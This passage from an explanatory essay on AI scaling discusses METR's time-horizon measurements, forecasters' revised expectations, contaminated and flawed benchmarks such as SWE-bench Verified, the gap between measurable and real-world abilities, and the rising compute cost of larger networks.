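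The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so it cannot tell whether the trend has continued.

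Progress was fast enough to surprise professional forecasters. Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions about AI progress in software engineering in January 2026. A month later, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that these predictions already felt "much too conservative".

None of these results shows how large a network must be. The developers of the leading closed models have not published parameter counts or training computation for their 2026 models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's improvement came from a larger network and how much from better data, longer reasoning or other methods. The results make it more plausible that some neural network can match people, but they are not evidence that such a network would be compact.

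### Contaminated benchmarks, narrow tests and rising costs

Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that any program will match human intelligence, argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that these had been in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which its designers built to limit such contamination, leading models initially scored about 23%. Landgrebe and Smith note that its problems are also harder, so contamination does not explain the whole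 difference.

Leaked solutions raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. Leaks are also a less convincing explanation for the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the foundation does not publish the puzzles it uses for verified scores. Developers can still train their models on similar games, so a high score might partly reflect practice with the format. But a model that had only memorised answers would not do well on puzzles it had not seen.

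A model may also do well on every test that researchers know how to score and still fail at work that is harder to measure. Scaling most reliably improves the quantity that training targets directly, and *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* warns that this quantity becomes less closely related to the abilities people want as models improve. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites as evidence both a mathematics breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easy to train and test models on them. Running a business offers few such checks, and a mistake may take months to show.

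Defenders of scaling reply that the same general models have improved at many kinds of task at once, and that lists of things networks could not do have quickly gone out of date. This is a good reason to expect further progress, but it does not show that networks can match the whole range of human cognition. Measuring models by the length of task they complete half the time also sets a low standard for many jobs.

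Rising cost is a more direct problem for the plan to build large networks. With GPT-3's exponent of 0.048, lowering the loss by 10% takes about nine times the computation, and halving it would take almost two million times as much. Dettmers expects such increases to become unaffordable soon. Much of the recent growth in computation has come from higher spending, which cannot keep multiplying indefinitely. Cotra assumed that a single training run would never cost more than 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

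Better methods offset part of the cost. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, so they do not show how much smaller the models became.
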